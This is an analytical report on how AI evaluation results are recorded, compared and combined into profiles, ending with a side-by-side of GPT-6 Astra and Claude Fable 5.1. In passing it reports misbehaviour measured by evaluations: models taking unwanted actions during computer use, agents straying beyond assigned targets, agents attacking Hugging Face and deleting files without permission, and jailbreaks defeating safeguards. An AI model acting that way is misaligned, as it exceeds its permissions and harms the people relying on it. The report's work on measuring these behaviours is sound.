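A reporting standard could have prevented the confusion by requiring each tester to name the harness. It can also prevent confusion about other settings, model and benchmark versions, and testers' ties to the developer. Naming the harness would have warned readers not to compare the two scores, but it would not have made the scores comparable.

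A reporting standard helps even less when two companies run different tests, or when a test is bad. For example, reporting every setting of a run on SWE-bench Pro would not fix its broken tasks.

AI models are easier to compare when they all take the same test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one such test from Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose new name ends in "Super Intelligence". Scale gave about 30 advanced models the same 600 chemistry questions, and the best model got roughly 67% right. The results make those models comparable, but only on one narrow subject.

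### A common record for results

Every Eval Ever is a file format for evaluation results and a public database of results in that format. Its makers belong to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluation methods. By May 2026 they had collected more than 200,000 results from sources that used 31 different formats. Each record has up to five parts:

1. The source: who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and whether the result comes from an actual run or from a paper or leaderboard.
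2. The model, and how the tester reached it, for example through the developer's own service or another company's.
3. The settings, such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.
4. The score, what it measures, whether higher is better, and the margin of error.
5. Optionally, every question, answer and mark.

If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing rather than filling in a default. If two testers report different scores, the database keeps both, as it does for LLaMA.

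The fourth part matters because one name can cover several measures. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A tester can report a perplexity of 5.47 or 8.79 from the same run of Llama-2-7B, depending on whether they average over tokens or words. Someone who compared one model's per-token figure with another's per-word figure could easily pick the wrong model.

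The optional fifth part can reveal errors that a total score hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public test suite, and compared their answers with the official ones. On one benchmark, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, all marked zero, while the new run produced real answers. On another, the two runs used different questions even though they followed the same recipe. Batzner and colleagues warn that records alone can't always explain the mismatches they reveal.

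Most records leave out much of the information the format allows. Averaged over the 31 formats, only 23% of records include the temperature and 27% name the platform that ran the model. If every record counts equally, only 2% name the platform, because the largest sources are among the least complete.

### From a record to an evaluation card

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that makes Every Eval Ever's records easier to interpret. They based it on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with practitioners (the paper gives their number as both 10 and 12). The tool combines the records with public catalogues of models and with benchmark descriptions that a language model writes from papers and dataset pages.

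The tool first has to identify different names for the same model, metric or benchmark. Every Eval Ever's list of its most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names, the tool had correctly matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks.

The tool then joins each result to a description of the benchmark. This saves a great deal of work, but it can also attach the wrong facts to a score. In one of the paper's examples, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scores 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The tool attaches a description of GPQA, which lists 448 questions. But Diamond is a subset of GPQA with 198 questions, and the unrounded score exactly matches 167 correct answers out of 198. A reader who used 448 to calculate the 95% margin of error would get about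 3.4 points instead of about 5.1.

Finally, the tool places each score on a path with five levels. Reuel and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a collection of competition problems:

| Level | What it identifies | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
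| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path limits the claim to one organisation's run of one version of the test, so the score is not comparable with scores on other members of the MATH family.

But the path has no level for settings. Elsewhere, the paper lists Artificial Analysis's score for GPT-5 on MATH-500 as 98.9%. The two figures could come from different reasoning settings or different parts of the test.

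### Four signals

The tool then computes four signals meant to warn readers about problems with a result. The right-hand column shows the findings for GPT-5, which has 213 results on 118 benchmarks in the database.

| Signal | How the tool computes it | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flags a result without the temperature or the limit on output length; for agents, it also needs the harness, the plan and the limits of the test | 202 of 213 results flagged |
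| Completeness | Averages how fully 28 fields about the benchmark are filled in | 93% for the 64 benchmarks with a matching description, 11% for the rest |
| Provenance | Shows whether the developer, an outsider or both together reported the score, and lists risks linked to the benchmark | 27 results from the developer, 186 from others |
| Comparability | Flags scores that differ by more than 5% of the scale, between setups or between reporters | MATH-500 scores run from 84.7% to 98.9% |

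For the MATH-500 score, provenance is simple: Artificial Analysis did not develop GPT-5, so the result is third-party. For comparability, the tool takes the highest and lowest scores from the three organisations that reported one:

(98.9 − 84.7) / 100 = 0.142

That is well above 0.05, so the scores diverge. The warning is a reason to look further before relying on the 99.4%, but it doesn't show which score is right. The lowest score comes from LLM Stats, which collects results from elsewhere, so the error may have occurred in another organisation's test or when the result was copied.

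The 5% rule is crude because it ignores sampling error. On a test with 48 questions, two runs that differ by three answers would trigger the warning, even though that difference could easily happen by chance. A four-point gap on a test with thousands of questions could be real but would not trigger the warning.

The reproducibility signal has a more serious gap, since its required fields don't include reasoning effort, which greatly affected Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A tester could fill in every required field without reporting that setting and get no warning.

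Readers can view the signals in technical detail or as plain sentences for officials and other non-specialists. In the plain version, a missing setting appears as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The tool gives no grades and sets no pass mark.

### The audit and its denominators

Reuel and colleagues ran the tool on 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. (The paper gives two slightly different totals, 101,843 and 101,955.) Their main findings use different denominators, so the percentages are easy to misquote:

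| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one minimal reproducibility field is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Only one party reported a score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark |
| Scores from different parties differ by more than 5% of the scale | 7.2% | The roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporter |
| Scores from different organisations differ by more than 5% of the scale | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores on the same metric |

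The last two rows differ because the 7.2% counts pairs that apparently had no shared metric as if they agreed. There are at least 700 such pairs, since the 181 groups can cover at most 181 of the roughly 900. The 51.9% is therefore the better guide to how often scores disagree when they can be compared.

The 181 groups are a tiny, unrepresentative part of the database, so the result doesn't mean that half of all published scores are unreliable. The rate of disagreement also varies widely between benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, two or more organisations had reported scores for 166 models, and the tool flagged disagreements for only six.

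Some disagreements may also come from matching results for different models that share a name. One of the six is Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, another evaluator. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

The audit also found that benchmarks are poorly documented, with a median completeness of 10.7%, the equivalent of three fields out of 28. This finding depends heavily on the tool, which had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For GPT-5, benchmarks without a description averaged 11% completeness. The median benchmark is therefore probably one for which the tool had no description, though its creators may have documented it well in their own paper.

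### Missing from the database or from the document?

The same doubt applies to the 96.5%, because a setting that is missing from the database may still appear in a system card. Someone who copies a score from a launch page can easily omit the footnotes, such as OpenAI's note about the harness it used for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

This matters most for the audit's harshest finding about developers. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' records contained none of the basic reproducibility settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Developers may disclose less, but the gap may also come from how results are recorded. Outsiders often use standard testing software that saves the settings automatically, while a developer's score may reach the database as only a number from a table.

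Reuel and colleagues accept that the database is not a complete census and that the results it lacks probably differ from those it has. They also argue that the gaps are in the public record and would appear in any tool that used the same sources. They are right about such tools, but that doesn't show that the original documents have the same gaps. Checking 100 developers' scores against the original system cards would do much to settle the question.

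Some of the gap is almost certainly real, since none of the three company reports that Reed and colleagues graded fully described its elicitation. The safest reading of the audit is that people who rely on public databases and leaderboards will usually lack the settings they need. The audit isn't evidence that developers withheld those settings in 96.5% of cases.

Results reported only by the developer were most common for benchmarks of agents (15.1%) and general ability (12.5%), but rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). This is mildly reassuring, because it means outsiders run the public safety tests.

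But many of the tests used in release decisions are private, such as OpenAI's simulation of its internal coding work. Only the developer can report results on these, so the developer-only share would be higher in a database built from system cards. Since 98.2% of pairs have a single reporter, an outside result is usually the only one for its pair and does not confirm a result from the developer.

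### Other formats

Reuel and colleagues compare their tool with 15 earlier formats and tools, one of them confusingly called EvalCards. They conclude that none of the others combines reporting rules, run data and descriptions of benchmarks. The others still have their uses:

- BenchmarkCards describe a test itself, whichever model takes it, including how its creators built it, how it is scored and where it falls short.
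- Eval Factsheets document an evaluation as a whole, but they don't store the data from each run.
- The CLeAR principles ask that documentation be comparable, legible, actionable and robust. They are advice for people who design forms.

More specialised formats cover a single topic in more detail. STREAM covers chemical and biological tests, while Audit Cards and AEF-1 cover the evaluator's access and independence. *Frontier Lag* (2026) adds VERSIO-AI, a checklist for academic studies that test off-the-shelf models, and proposes merging it into existing guidelines where suitable ones exist. Merging is a sensible way to limit the number of forms, because an evaluator who tests a model's knowledge of viruses could already be asked to complete four of them with many of the same answers.

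### NIST's drafts

The US standards agency NIST is working on several documents that are easy to confuse. The most relevant to benchmark scores is AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A final version may since have replaced the draft.

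AI 800-2 is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who run tests. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article from a French-language security site, reports that the draft recommends recording settings such as reasoning effort and temperature, and giving each agent a fixed budget, for example 500,000 weighted tokens. The draft also recommends canary strings, unique pieces of text placed in a test so that developers can check whether the test ended up in a model's training data.

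These practices would prevent several of the mismatches that make results hard to compare today, especially unequal budgets. But testers would still choose their own benchmarks. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft from Princeton researchers, also argues that accuracy is not enough and asks NIST to make reliability a separate objective. For example, two agents could both complete 70% of tasks on average, but one might succeed on the same tasks every time while the other's successes varied unpredictably from run to run.

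The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers readers to AI 800-2 for the extra problems of testing agents. It does not cover how to design an evaluation or how to interpret its results, the two matters that a reader of system cards would most want settled.

NIST's second document, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), outlines an international standard for AI testing. NIST says the field is changing too fast for detailed rules, so the standard will give organisations a framework for choosing their own methods. The standard will also define terms that people in AI use inconsistently, such as "red teaming".

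NIST plans to submit the finished draft to the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If that committee and its international counterpart adopt the draft, NIST will have no more say over the result than any other contributor. In August 2026, NIST still listed the document as a draft outline, so a finished standard is probably years away.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supported this outline but asked NIST for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models, because their possible uses and risks are hard to list in advance. It contrasted these models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, which has a narrow task and well-understood risks. It also asked NIST to distinguish a model from the finished system with its safeguards. Both requests are reasonable, and the second would help anyone who compares system cards.

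The Forum also wanted more weight on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Marginal risk is reasonable to consider when deciding whether to release a model, but the estimate depends on which tools count as the baseline, as with OpenAI's choice of 2021 as its baseline year. The Forum recommended its own technical reports as a source for the new guidance, so the companies under evaluation would help write the rules for their own evaluations.

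A third NIST document, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), deals more directly with what companies publish. It offers a first draft of templates for documenting models and datasets, and lists fields that such documents should or could include. Comments were due by 16 September, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). If developers adopted these templates, readers would at least know where to look for a fact and could see when it was missing.

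The fourth, AI 200-2, could instead make evaluations harder to compare. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build evaluations around their own objectives. A hospital that wants an AI system for its own records needs such a method. But another hospital with different objectives would build a different test, and nobody could compare their results.

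### Who fills in the forms

Developers supply very little of the data in Every Eval Ever. About 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and another 12% come from Hugging Face. Google DeepMind is listed as the source of 108 runs, or 0.05%. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't listed as sources, although their models are among the most tested in the database.

The effort needed to take part depends on the tester's software. Batzner and colleagues provide converters for three common testing frameworks, including Inspect, which UK AISI developed. Testers who use one of these frameworks can produce a record with little extra work. A developer with its own internal harness would have to write a converter or fill in the fields by hand. The format is also poorly suited to some evidence, including votes like Arena's and tests in which several agents interact.

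Sharing evaluation results can save a lot of money, but mostly for people other than the developer that shares them. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating just the runs already in the database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting failed attempts or the higher cost of testing agents. A developer that reports its settings mainly makes its claims easier for outsiders to check, and one that omits them gets only a warning on a website that few customers will visit.

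Evaluation Cards avoids part of this problem by collecting published data automatically instead of asking developers to complete another form. Rebuilding the whole database takes less than 20 minutes on an ordinary server. Volunteers still have to correct mismatched names and update the software. If fewer than two active maintainers remain, the project will only fix errors and security faults until others join.

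Wider adoption would bring a different danger, that developers could present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. Reuel and colleagues warn against this because the score, like a STREAM score, measures only how much developers disclose. They decided against grades and pass marks partly for this reason, but they accept that they can't prevent the misreading.

MMLU-Pro's description fills 26 of the 28 fields, yet 98% of the 5,079 results on it lack a basic setting. Contamination doesn't count towards completeness, because the tool records it only as free text about a benchmark's limitations. A benchmark could therefore get a near-perfect score for documentation even if every leading model had memorised its answers.

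## Building a profile that compares models

A complete evaluation card describes how evaluators ran a test, but readers still have to work out which of two models is more useful or less dangerous. A capability and safety profile is meant to help them compare models by summarising each one on the same fixed set of dimensions, such as coding, hacking ability and resistance to misuse.

Several organisations already publish something similar, though most cover only ability or only safety, and some rate the company instead of the model. They also use quite different methods to turn the evidence into a result.

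### Choices behind a profile

The designer of a profile has to choose its dimensions, the tests for each one, the scale, any weights, how to handle missing evidence, and when to update the profile.

Two dimensions are worth separating if a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* points to studies in which training to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A profile with a single row for "responsible behaviour" would hide that trade-off.

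A shorter profile is easier to use but leaves more out. Campsie and colleagues aimed to fit the most useful findings from hundreds of pages onto something the size of a Pokémon card. Many people will read only the card, but it has little room for the settings behind each result. Leaving something off in effect gives it a weight of zero. Campsie and colleagues also warn that some of the most important properties are the hardest to measure, so a card made from the available numbers will tend to overrepresent what is easy to test.

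The scale can be relative or absolute. If 100 on a relative scale means "as good as the best model so far", every new record lowers the scores of all the other models, although they haven't changed. On an absolute scale, old scores stay the same, but the designer has to define each level without referring to any model.

Missing evidence is harder to handle. Suppose a profile has three dimensions scored from 0 to 100, and a model has 80 on two of them and no result on the third. Averaging the two known scores gives 80, which rewards the developer for skipping a test that the model might have failed. Counting the missing result as zero gives 53, as if the model had failed completely. The missing score could be anything from 0 to 100, so it's more accurate, though less convenient, to report the average as a range from 53 to 87.

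The reason a score is missing matters too. In OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, Astra has scores in all 40 rows and Claude Fable 5.1 has scores in 17. Fable 5.1 has scores in nine of the ten rows on coding and academic subjects, but in only two of the eleven on cybersecurity and alignment. The table marks every missing score with the same dash. According to a footnote, three of the scores are missing because Fable 5.1 refused most of the questions on those tests, which cover biology and medicinal chemistry. A drug company would want to know that, so a profile should print "refused" there instead of a dash.

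The update rule has to cover product changes as well as new models. At launch, Astra refused advanced hacking work, such as writing a program to prove that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI planned to introduce less restrictive safeguards in the following weeks through its Daybreak programme. The model would be the same, but a profile's row on safeguards would be out of date for anyone with the new access.

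### Combining tests into one number

The best-known composite scores measure ability. In version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives a score of 53 to both Fable 5.1 and Astra, 51 to Claude Opus 5 and 47 to GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran Astra and Fable at maximum effort and used a fallback model when Fable refused.

The tie depends on the version of the index. OpenAI's launch table quotes version 4.1.1:

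| | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

In the older version, Fable led Astra by 4.5 points, and Astra was almost level with Sol. In the newer one, Astra has caught up with Fable and leads Sol by six points. For version 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced the Terminal-Bench test with a newer edition and added a test on automating office workflows. The models were the same, so the changes in the tests are the most likely explanation. Both rankings can be correct because they measure slightly different sets of abilities.

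Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.0, which has nine tests in four categories, each worth 25% of the total. In Sebastian Raschka's gallery of language models, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 on knowledge work, 31.7 on general ability, 18.9 on coding and 13.0 on science, for a total of 26.0. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total, but a law firm would do much better with Mistral's model and a physics laboratory would do much worse. Raschka keeps the four scores next to the total for this reason.

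Epoch AI's Capabilities Index doesn't set weights in this way. It fits a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and estimates an ability *C* for each AI model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark at the same time:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. As in Arena's ratings, only the gap matters, in this case between ability and difficulty, so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The index can compare models that took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. This makes it useful for tracking progress over several years, by which time most of the original benchmarks have become too easy. But it reduces each model to one number, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at office work can get the same score as an all-rounder.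 The index also doesn't cover safeguards or alignment.

The Center for AI Safety applies the composite approach to safety in its AI Dashboard, which has a Risk Index that averages six tests, with lower scores being safer (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*). The organisation runs the tests itself on every model, which removes most of the mismatches between developers' own results. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6, when the dashboard launched in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro led on ability but came ninth on risk, so a single ranking combining the two would have been misleading.

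The average is harder to interpret than the separate tests. One of the six measures whether a model helps with virology questions that could have dangerous uses, and another measures whether it is overconfident about difficult academic questions. Two more use text-based games to see whether a model deceives or causes harm. In a plain average, a ten-point improvement on the overconfidence test cancels out ten points of extra help with dangerous virology, a trade very few people would accept.

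### Measuring what a task demands

An average score also says little about the next task. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but that figure is the same whether a user is about to give it the easiest problem in the competition or the hardest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the tasks instead. Their method has four steps:

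1. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, understanding other people's minds and five branches of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability at all, to "5+".
2. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which produced 289,944 ratings. The researchers checked how well its ratings agreed with those of people.
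3. An AI model answers the questions. For each kind of demand, the researchers plot how its success changes as the demand rises, and derive an ability level from the curve.
4. They compare the model's 18 ability levels with the demands of a new task to predict whether it will succeed.

A simplified example from the paper has four abilities. A model with levels (1, 2, 4, 2) attempts a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). It will probably fail, because the task needs level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2. Its strength on the third ability doesn't help. Comparing averages would hide this shortfall, since the model's average level is 2.25 and the task's average demand is only 1.25.

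Two of the 18 scales measure things that make a question harder or easier without changing the ability it requires. One is volume, since ten simple additions that must all be right are harder to pass than one but need no more mathematical skill. The other is how unusual the question is, since a model may have seen a common one in training. A further scale, outside the 18, records how easily someone could guess the answer. When Zhou and colleagues rated common benchmarks on these scales, they found that many lacked questions at some levels of difficulty or depended on abilities they weren't supposed to test.

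They tried the method on 15 language models. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at understanding people's minds. The method's predictions for individual questions were better than those from methods that learn directly from the text, especially on benchmarks the predictor had not seen.

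This is the best of the designs for comparing abilities over time, because adding a new model such as Astra would not change the profiles of older ones. The scales are open-ended in principle, but the rubrics group everything from level 5 upwards together, so separating today's leading models would require further levels and harder questions. The published profiles date from March 2025, include neither Astra nor Fable, and cover only what models can do. Zhou and colleagues say others could extend the scales to tendencies that affect safety, but a tendency to deceive may not rise steadily with the "demand" of a task the way failure at mathematics does.

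*Scales++* (2025) reuses 16 of the dimensions to pick a small set of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark. GPT-4o rates each task from 0 to 5 on each dimension. Testing models on fewer questions could reduce the computing needed to update a profile.

### Grading answers to dangerous requests

AILuminate, from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, grades how chat systems respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes twelve hazard categories and more than 24,000 prompts, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. The categories include violent crime, weapons, privacy, defamation, and bad medical or legal advice.

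A tester sends the prompts to the system, and a group of specially trained AI models classifies each answer as breaking the rules or not. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the system then gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, for each hazard and overall. The grades depend on the percentage of answers that break the rules, generally compared with the performance of two reference systems.

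The reference systems make the grades easier to understand but less stable. A system that breaks the rules in 1% of answers could be graded Good against one pair of reference systems and only Fair against a safer pair. Anyone comparing grades from different years should therefore check the percentages and whether the reference systems have changed.

Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned grades of Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but every model did worse when testers used jailbreaks. A buyer who saw only the ordinary grade would learn little about how the system would handle a determined attacker. MLCommons has a draft jailbreak benchmark that measures how much a system's performance drops under attack. The drop alone can mislead, because a system that already performs poorly has less room to get worse. A profile should therefore show performance in ordinary use, performance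 under attack, and the difference between them.

AILuminate has the advantage of testing every system with the same prompts and grading method, but it covers only part of safety. A system that refused every request would break no rules and earn an excellent grade, so a profile also needs a measure of usefulness. The grade doesn't cover what an agent does with access to a company's files, or how much a model without safeguards could help someone build a weapon. MLCommons publishes results in English and French, and a system with good grades in those languages could do worse in others.

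### Rating the developer

Developer ratings assess companies rather than individual models. The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), still the latest in early December, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include whether a company protects whistleblowers, has a credible safety framework and lets outsiders test its models before release.

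| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
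| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a grade for every area within their expertise. They could weigh the indicators as they liked. The Institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six area grades.

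Each area counts equally towards the total, but the areas have different numbers of indicators, so the indicators do not all carry the same weight. If the reviewers had weighted all indicators within an area equally, each of the four on existential safety would have counted for about 4.2% of the total, and each of the ten on information sharing for about 1.7%. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual weights, because the reviewers chose their own and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

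Small differences in score can also change a company's letter grade. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 earned it a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition. With seven reviewers, not all of whom graded every area, a gap of 0.02 is too small to be meaningful.

The overall ranking can mislead readers who care about a particular area. Meta comes fourth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but both companies did better than Meta on current harms. That area has the most evidence about how models and safeguards perform, including four sets of safety benchmarks. Meta's lead comes from the other areas, which deal largely with documents, procedures and governance.

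eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. Any rating of Anthropic applies equally to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, although their safeguards differ. The Index also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, three months before Anthropic released either of them and a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

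A company's rating is still relevant to anyone who will depend on the company for years. They can't test next year's model, but they can ask whether the company protects staff who report problems and whether it has kept its promises. But the Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, can't verify companies' claims, and struggles to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and answering it is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably refuse to sign that, so the indicator partly measures agreement with a policy position.

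### Astra and Fable 5.1 side by side

The table below applies these ideas to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, without giving a total score. "Yes" in the last column means that one tester independent of both companies ran both models on the same version of a test. "OpenAI only" means that OpenAI ran both models itself. "Not reported" means that OpenAI's launch table has no score for Fable 5.1.

| Dimension and measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Directly comparable? |
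|---|---|---|---|
| General ability: Artificial Analysis index, version 4.3 | 53 | 53 | Yes |
| Work with documents: GDP.pdf | 33.2% | 26.2% | Yes |
| Coding for real users: Arena's Coding Index, 22 November | 1,279 | 1,263 | Yes |
| Medical answers: HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 58.1% | OpenAI only |
| Mathematics: FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2 | 97.6% | 87.8% | No: OpenAI's table doesn't say who tested Fable or with what settings |
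| Computer use: OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | Tested on a modified version | No: Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading |
| New puzzles: ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% | Not reported | No |
| Hacking ability: ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.4% (from Mythos) | No: Astra had no six-hour limit |
| Help with biological weapons | About 58% on SecureBio's virology test | Mythos 5.1 judged below CB-2 | No: a test score against a verdict on a threshold |
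| Resistance to jailbreaks | More robust than GPT-5.6 Sol | Outside testers attacked its cyber safeguards | No: different attacks and safeguards |
| Unwanted actions during computer use (lower is better) | 2.4% | 9.5% | OpenAI only |
| Straying outside the assigned target: ExploitGym with planted flags (lower is better) | 0% | Not reported | No |
| Developer's verdict on alignment | "Most aligned model" | Low risk, up from very low | No: each company compares with its own earlier position |

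Only three of the 13 rows allow a direct comparison by an independent tester, and all three are about ability. They don't show which model is harder to misuse or more likely to exceed its instructions. If we also accept OpenAI's tests of its rival's model, two more rows allow a direct comparison, one of them on alignment.

Even the three independent rows don't separate the models by much. The general index is a tie, and Arena's 16-point gap is small. The widest gap is on GDP.pdf, a test of professional questions about long documents. The test draws on 100 PDFs, and a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion the experts set (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Assuming one task per document and independent results for the models, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 points. A task-by-task comparison would probably narrow that margin, but a seven-point lead on so few tasks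 is still weak evidence. The first two rows may also overlap, because Artificial Analysis published the GDP.pdf results with version 4.2 of the general index.

OpenAI's test of unwanted actions is the most informative safety row. OpenAI chose tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour and ran all the models with a generic harness and without the extra protections it normally adds to its own products. It found misbehaviour about four times as often in Fable 5.1 as in Astra. OpenAI has an obvious conflict of interest, but the test doesn't simply favour its models, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the worst rate of all at 22.0%, worse than Claude Fable 5 (18.3%), Claude Opus 5 (11.5%) and Fable 5.1.

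It is harder to know whether OpenAI prepared Astra for this kind of task. A company that owns a test can look for the same failures during training, while its rivals see the test only when the results appear. OpenAI also says the companies' safeguards and computer tools still differed. So the row is decent evidence that Astra behaves better on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that it would do so on tasks Anthropic had chosen.

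The row on hacking needs two corrections. OpenAI used Mythos's score for Fable, so the score doesn't describe the product that most Anthropic customers can buy. OpenAI also removed the benchmark's six-hour limit for its own models. It says they are fast enough that this makes little difference. That is plausible, but readers can't check it from the table.

OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 graded the medical answers, including those that Opus 5 gave in Fable's place. OpenAI later corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, so the 63.4% is worth checking against the revised card.

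Some of the empty safety rows would be fairly easy to fill. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI launched a ranking that measures how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each model reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions. The ranking predates Astra and Fable 5.1, but running the same test on both would make the jailbreak row a direct comparison. Arena's Alignment Index could do the same for some of the behaviour rows.

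### Why a single total misleads

Many readers will want to know which model wins. Suppose models A and B have complete, fully comparable scores on two dimensions, where higher is safer:

| | Misuse safeguards | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 |
| Model B | 70 | 75 |

A total needs weights. If misuse safeguards count for 0.7 and alignment for 0.3, model A wins:

A: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78

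B: 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 75 = 71.5

If safeguards count for 0.4 and alignment for 0.6, model B wins:

A: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66

B: 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 75 = 73

The ranking reverses when the weight on safeguards passes 5/9, or about 56%, even though the test results are the same. Equal weights put B ahead by 72.5 to 70, but choosing equal weights is also a judgement about what matters.

The right weights depend on what the model will do, so a single total can't serve every company. A company that offers a chatbot to millions of strangers has good reason to care most about misuse, since some of them will try to cause harm. A company that lets an agent work overnight on its own servers, with instructions only from trusted staff, should worry more about alignment.

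A weighted average also assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Model A's excellent safeguards against malicious users don't help a customer whose agent deletes files without permission. Requiring a minimum score on each dimension is often better for safety, because a high score in one area can't hide a dangerous result in another. If a buyer requires at least 60 on each dimension, B qualifies and A doesn't, whatever the weights. Setting the minimum is also a judgement, but the buyer can state and defend it.

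Totals are useful to researchers who track progress across hundreds of models and need a summary. They also help other readers, few of whom have time to read 37 indicators for nine companies every six months. If the publisher also provides the separate scores and their weights, readers can recalculate the total to reflect their own priorities. The Future of Life Institute publishes the grades for each area, so readers can reweight those, but they can't see the private weights that reviewers used within each area.

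### What happens when people rely on a profile

If customers start choosing models by their profiles, developers will train for the tests. Test makers usually guard against this by keeping some questions private. AILuminate reserves half of its prompts for the official test and doesn't publish them, and the workflow test that Artificial Analysis added in version 4.3 also has a private set. Private questions make answers hard to memorise, but a company can still train a model on similar questions, as the experiments with Arena's data showed.

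A developer that trains its model to handle AILuminate's twelve hazards properly isn't cheating, because users get a safer chatbot. Training for a test becomes a problem when the test covers only a narrow sample of a broad tendency, as the planted-flag test does. Replacing some of the tests in each edition helps, particularly if testers run the old and new ones on the same models. If a model does much better than its rivals on the old tests but no better on the new ones, its developer probably trained it for the old ones.

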